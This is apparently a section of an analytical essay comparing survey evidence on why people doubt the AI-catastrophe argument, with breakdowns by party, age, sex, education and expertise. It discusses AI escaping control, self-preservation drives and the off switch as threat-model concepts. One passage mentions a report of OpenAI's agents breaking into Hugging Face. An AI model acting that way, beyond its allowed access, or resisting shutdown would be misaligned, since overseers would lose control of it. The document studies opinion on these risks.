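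A conversation with a chatbot would suit AI skeptics particularly well because their objections are ambiguous. When someone says that AI only does what it is programmed to do, the chatbot could ask what they mean and then answer that objection.

The researchers could also randomly assign half the skeptics to hear an answer to an objection they didn't raise. Suppose a woman says she would simply pull the plug. The chatbot would either explain why the people in charge might not notice the danger in time or argue that advanced AI may arrive sooner than she thinks. If her stated reason is what makes her skeptical, the first conversation should raise her estimate more. If the two conversations work equally well across many such people, their stated reasons probably aren't what keeps them skeptical.

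A skeptic who has just lost an argument to a chatbot may become more impressed with AI's capability, whatever the argument was about. The group that talks to the AI about cats and dogs would partly correct for this, but chatting about pets is less impressive than winning a debate. A human expert could hold some of the conversations instead.

The researchers should also measure belief in the step and in the catastrophe, rather than rely on support for regulation. In Engagious' July focus groups, people supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A rise in support would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had accepted the argument.

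Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of skeptics raise their estimate after talking about cats and dogs, and 30 percent do so after a good answer to their objection. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 300 skeptics in each group. They would need about 1,250 in each to distinguish an answer that leads 30 percent of skeptics to raise their estimate from one that leads 25 percent to do so. With one group for each of the five steps, the study would need more than 6,000 skeptics. If a quarter of adults are skeptics, the researchers would have to screen about 25,000 people.

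## Differences by education, politics, age and technical background

Democrats are somewhat more skeptical of an AI catastrophe than Republicans, but this doesn't mean that Democratic skeptics reject a different step of the argument. Even groups with equally many skeptics can reject different steps. Most published crosstabs, the tables that split a poll's answers by group, show only which groups are more skeptical. To find out whether their reasons differ, researchers would have to compare only the skeptics in each group, and very few have done so.

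### Party, income and sex

The most useful crosstabs come from the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which the same people answered questions about capability, control and destruction. The crosstabs don't include education, and income is a poor substitute, though the nearest available, because a graduate student may earn much less than a plumber who never went to college. The table shows the share of each group that chose the more doubtful answer about what AI will do.

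| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence | 64% | 57% | 64% | 55% | 67% | 64% |
| Unlikely that AI will perform any intellectual task | 38% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Unlikely that AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 39% | 34% | 43% | 41% | 38% | 33% |
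| Unlikely that AI will become too advanced to control | 41% | 34% | 34% | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Unlikely that AI will destroy humanity | 52% | 44% | 43% | 44% | 43% | 54% |

Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. Each party group has 500 to 560 people, and two groups of that size must differ by almost 8 points before we can reasonably rule out chance. The only gap that large between Democrats and Republicans is the 9-point gap on destruction. Even that gap is not very reliable, because 50 percent of Harris voters and 45 percent of Trump voters called destruction unlikely, a difference that could easily be chance. The 10-point gap between people with the highest and lowest incomes is a little more reliable.

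Which party looks more skeptical also depends on how strictly we define a skeptic. Republicans chose both extreme answers more often than Democrats did. Twenty-seven percent of Republicans called the destruction of humanity "very likely", compared with 15 percent of Democrats, and 16 percent called it "not likely at all", compared with 12 percent. If we count only people who dismiss the danger outright, the parties are about equal.

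Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say, may explain some of the party gap. At least 30 percent of Republicans called it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control, compared with at least 23 percent of Democrats. But a slightly smaller share of Republicans than Democrats called the hopeful prediction about cancer and climate change likely, so Republicans weren't simply agreeing with everything.

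The crosstabs show almost nothing about which step each party's skeptics reject. Among Democrats who think destruction unlikely, anywhere from 0 to 79 percent could also doubt that AI will escape control, and the range is the same for Republicans. The share who doubt that AI will perform any intellectual task could be anywhere from 0 to 73 percent among Democratic skeptics and from 0 to 81 percent among Republican skeptics.

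Democrats are 9 points more doubtful than Republicans about destruction and 7 points more doubtful about a loss of control, but only 3 points more doubtful that AI will perform any intellectual task, and no more likely to say AI will never surpass people. This pattern weakly suggests that the extra Democratic skeptics mostly trust people to keep control. However, the 7-point gap could be chance, and the Democrats who doubt a loss of control may not be the ones who doubt destruction.

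Fifty-two percent of men and 42 percent of women called destruction unlikely, and with more than 850 people in each group, that gap is probably not due to chance. Yet men and women gave nearly identical answers about control (37 and 38 percent called its loss unlikely) and about whether AI will perform any intellectual task (35 and 37 percent). Doubt about these two steps therefore doesn't easily explain why men were more skeptical of destruction. At least 29 percent of male skeptics expect AI to become too advanced to control, compared with at least 10 percent of female skeptics.

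Perhaps more men than women think that an AI beyond human control would be harmless, which is an objection to misalignment, or that people would survive it. Men were also more hopeful, with 66 percent of them expecting AI to help solve problems like cancer, compared with 54 percent of women. But the poll had no question about an AI's goals, so this is a guess.

### A party split over how well AI thinks

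In the Economist poll of May and June 2026, YouGov found Republicans almost evenly divided on how AI's thinking and reasoning compare with people's. Forty-three percent rated AI's worse, and 42 percent rated it the same or better. Among Democrats and Independents, "worse" was clearly the more common answer.

Most of the apparent party split on capability is a difference in how willing people were to give an opinion. Among all Americans, 43 percent also said "worse", so Democrats and Independents together can't have said it noticeably more often than Republicans did. They were less likely to say "the same" or "better", so more of them must have been unsure. The question also covered only AI today.

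Republicans were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. Forty-six percent expected a positive effect and 28 percent a negative one, while Democrats and Independents leaned negative. Together with the Yahoo/YouGov result, this suggests that a group can be relatively hopeful about AI in their own lives and also relatively likely to say it will destroy humanity. The two polls were seven months apart and had different samples, so different Republicans may hold each view.

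### Education

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults that breaks down answers by education. AI was seen as very or extremely risky for society by 48 percent of people with no education beyond high school, 49 percent of those with some college and 48 percent of those with a four-year degree. The share who saw little or no risk rose only from 13 to 16 percent across the same groups. Answers also differed very little by party.

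Other opinions in the survey did vary with education. Support for federal funding of AI research rose from 35 percent in the least educated group to 54.5 percent in the most educated. People with degrees therefore seem more likely to support funding AI research, but no more likely than others to think it is safe.

But "risky for society" can mean anything from fake videos to extinction, so two groups could worry equally overall while one thinks mostly about jobs and the other about a takeover. The survey's most relevant question was whether generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, but Eom and colleagues give no breakdown of the answers. If people without degrees agreed much more often than people with them, that would suggest that education affects doubts about goals or control, even though it doesn't affect overall worry.

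### Age

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, the youngest and oldest adults were the most skeptical.

| Answer | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence | 65% | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| Unlikely that AI will perform any intellectual task | 39% | 36% | 33% | 39% |
| Unlikely that AI will become too advanced to control | 45% | 36% | 32% | 39% |
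| Unlikely that AI will destroy humanity | 55% | 42% | 41% | 53% |

The same groups are the most doubtful in every row, so these results don't suggest that different age groups doubt different steps. Compared with people aged 45 to 64, adults under 30 were 14 points more doubtful about destruction, 13 points more doubtful about a loss of control, and 6 points more doubtful on each question about capability. The first two gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

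Young adults do worry about AI, though. In the Wisconsin survey, conducted earlier the same month, 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 called AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those over 65. Both results make sense if young people worry about finding work or telling what is real but don't expect AI to kill everyone. They are harder to reconcile with another result from the Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which adults under 30 were the least likely to expect a mostly negative effect on humanity (42 percent, against 55 percent of people aged 45 to 64). Someone can consider a technology both risky and good on balance, but differences between the questions probably also explain part of the gap.

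Older people rate AI's current abilities lower. In the Economist poll, 47 percent of Americans aged 45 and over said AI thinks and reasons worse than people, compared with 38 percent of those under 45. The Yahoo/YouGov poll found no such gap in predictions about the future, so many older people may see the same weaknesses in today's AI that skeptics do but still expect AI to overcome them.

Only one study compares the reasons that ordinary skeptics of different ages give. Rethink Priorities divided the 342 people who disagreed with the CAIS statement into a younger half and an older half. The younger half more often said that other priorities mattered more (43.3 percent, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half). The older half more often said that AI would not cause extinction (28.4 percent, compared with 19.1 percent of the younger half).

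The first gap is fairly convincing. If age made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about three times in a thousand. Rethink Priorities considers the gap plausible because many of the answers mentioned climate change or other progressive causes, though it admits it came up with this explanation only after seeing the result. The evidence for the second gap is much weaker. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and with eight themes to compare, chance would produce at least one such gap about a third of the time. The two gaps may also be partly the same finding. Most people mentioned only one theme, so a group that mentions climate change more often will tend to mention other themes less.

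Both gaps concern the two further claims, about priority and extinction. Rethink Priorities reported no age difference in objections to any of the five steps, but it could easily have missed one, because the younger and older halves of its sample had only about 171 people each. For a theme that about 9 percent of skeptics mention, such as control, the study had a 90 percent chance of detecting an age difference only if the true shares were about ten points apart, for example 4 percent of the younger half and 14 percent of the older. If 12 percent of older skeptics and 6 percent of younger ones trusted in human control, the study would probably not have detected the difference.

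"Older" also meant little more than "over 30" in this study, because the median age was 30 and the average under 34. The comparison is mostly between people in their twenties and people in their thirties and forties, so it can't explain why people over 65 are skeptical.

### What AI professionals doubt

People who build AI might reject different steps from everyone else, since they know how the systems work. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 of them to rate objections from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

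| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

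Of the three objections, academics agreed most with the one about timelines and industry professionals with the one about goals. Both groups agreed least with the one about the off switch. AI professionals also strongly doubted that existing methods can produce AGI, but this is only partly an objection to capability, since researchers may invent better methods.

The differences between academics and industry are too small to trust with so few people in the sample. The published averages for industry are all multiples of 1/14, and those for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7, so the two groups apparently had just 14 and 7 people. The gap between academics and industry on goals could easily be chance.

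Safety researchers differ from academics far more over control than over goals. The gap between the two groups is more than one and a half points on a five-point scale on the off switch, compared with half a point on whether AIs will be tools without goals. However, most of these safety researchers came from one fellowship program in Cambridge and may have learned their views on the off switch from the same people.

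Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who think AIs will have no goals also tend to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, people who expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves also tend to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who wanted to build AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated the statement 1.8.

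If ordinary skeptics think the same way, asking which step they reject first may be partly misleading. Somebody who pictures AI as a kind of calculator finds the steps about goals, misalignment and control absurd all at once, rather than examining each in turn and stopping at the weakest. The step that person mentions may depend on which one the question brings to mind. But the clusters are only tendencies among experts, and many people must have given mixed answers. Fifty-one percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and 43 percent called catastrophic risks overstated, so the two groups could overlap a good deal.

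### German experts and the German public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI will be or do in ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

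| In ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +25 | +30 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

The experts were much more skeptical than the public, mainly about whether AI will see people as a threat, escape control and destroy humanity. They were almost as likely as the public to say that AI will surpass human abilities, and more likely to say that it will make independent decisions. An average of about 25 experts rated each statement, so a gap needs to be nearly 30 points to be meaningful. Only the gaps on threat, escape and destruction are larger than that.

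This is better evidence about steps than the party crosstabs, because the two groups disagree much more on some steps than on others. It still describes whole groups rather than the skeptics in them. The ratings are also not conditional on earlier steps, so some of the experts' doubt about a loss of control may be doubt about capability. The phrase "considers humans as a threat", like "hostile" in the 2016 essay experiment, describes misalignment poorly.

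Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The experts were 78 percent men and had a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was just under half men and had a median age of 51. In the American poll, men were 10 percentage points more likely than women to doubt that AI will destroy humanity. Brauner and colleagues recruited many of the experts through their own professional contacts, who may share their outlook.

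In the American forecasting survey, by contrast, experts considered an AI disaster more likely than the public did, but the question covered disasters far smaller than the end of humanity. The German experts were also more certain than the public that criminals will misuse AI (+91 against +68). A technical background may therefore make people more likely to expect AI to cause accidents and crimes but less likely to expect it to end humanity.

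### National security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports on a survey of 111 national security professionals, which the Institute for Security and Technology conducted in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. The respondents included retired generals and former senior officials, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

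Few of them seem to have been skeptical about timelines. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the results, gives 2032 as the median best guess for AGI. Thirty-three percent expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control with no way to regain it. At least half guessed 2032 or earlier, so at least 17 percent expected AGI by then but did not expect a permanent loss of control within ten years. Those people, at least, doubt a step that comes after capability and timelines.

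Forty percent gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. The other 60 percent or so gave a lower figure, but they can't all be called skeptics, because more than half of the whole group said the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was already at or above the level they found acceptable. At least a tenth must therefore have held both views. People who plan for wars are used to taking unlikely disasters seriously, while a member of the public who thought a catastrophe had a 3 percent chance might just tell a pollster it was "unlikely".

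The partnership with a campaigning organization may have affected who agreed to take part, because officials who dismiss concerns about losing control have less reason to answer seventy questions about AI.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism

Field suggests that skepticism among AI experts may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Sixty-three percent of his respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

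Safety researchers account for some of that difference. They know the terms from their work, and none of the seven can have agreed about the off switch, because their average answer was 1.29. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out raises the figure from 15 percent to a little over 20 percent. Only about 20 people who knew the term would then remain, so the rest of the gap could plausibly be chance. The link with doubts about goals is weaker still. Twenty-nine percent of those who knew about instrumental convergence thought AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't.

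Even a solid link between knowing AI safety terms and being concerned about AI wouldn't show which came first. Somebody who is sure that AI can't have goals has little reason to read about what would happen if it did. Similarly, most astronomers couldn't define a "trine", an angle between planets in a horoscope, and learning the definition wouldn't make them believe in astrology. The safety literature may contain much better arguments than astrology does, but in both fields believers will know more of the vocabulary than doubters. People may also pick up both the terms and the concern from friends and colleagues.

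The evidence is mixed on whether people are skeptical because they lack information. At the Harvard book talk, people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, as we would expect if they were. But Field's own small reading experiment found no clear effect. And 77 percent of his respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, far more than knew the literature well. Many of them must have become concerned in some way other than by studying it.

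Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the arguments about its safety may push people's views in opposite directions. The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. In Germany, the academics who knew most about AI were the least afraid that it would destroy humanity. Yet Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. A survey that measures only how much people "know about AI" will mix these effects together.

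A university could separate the effect of studying AI safety from self-selection by adding two weeks on the subject to a random half of the classes in a required machine-learning course. Because the course is required, skeptics would have to attend too. If students in those classes later became less confident than the others that a dangerous AI could be switched off, we would know that unfamiliarity with AI safety had been part of the reason for that confidence. The researchers should also ask about timelines and goals, since the lessons might change only one of these beliefs.
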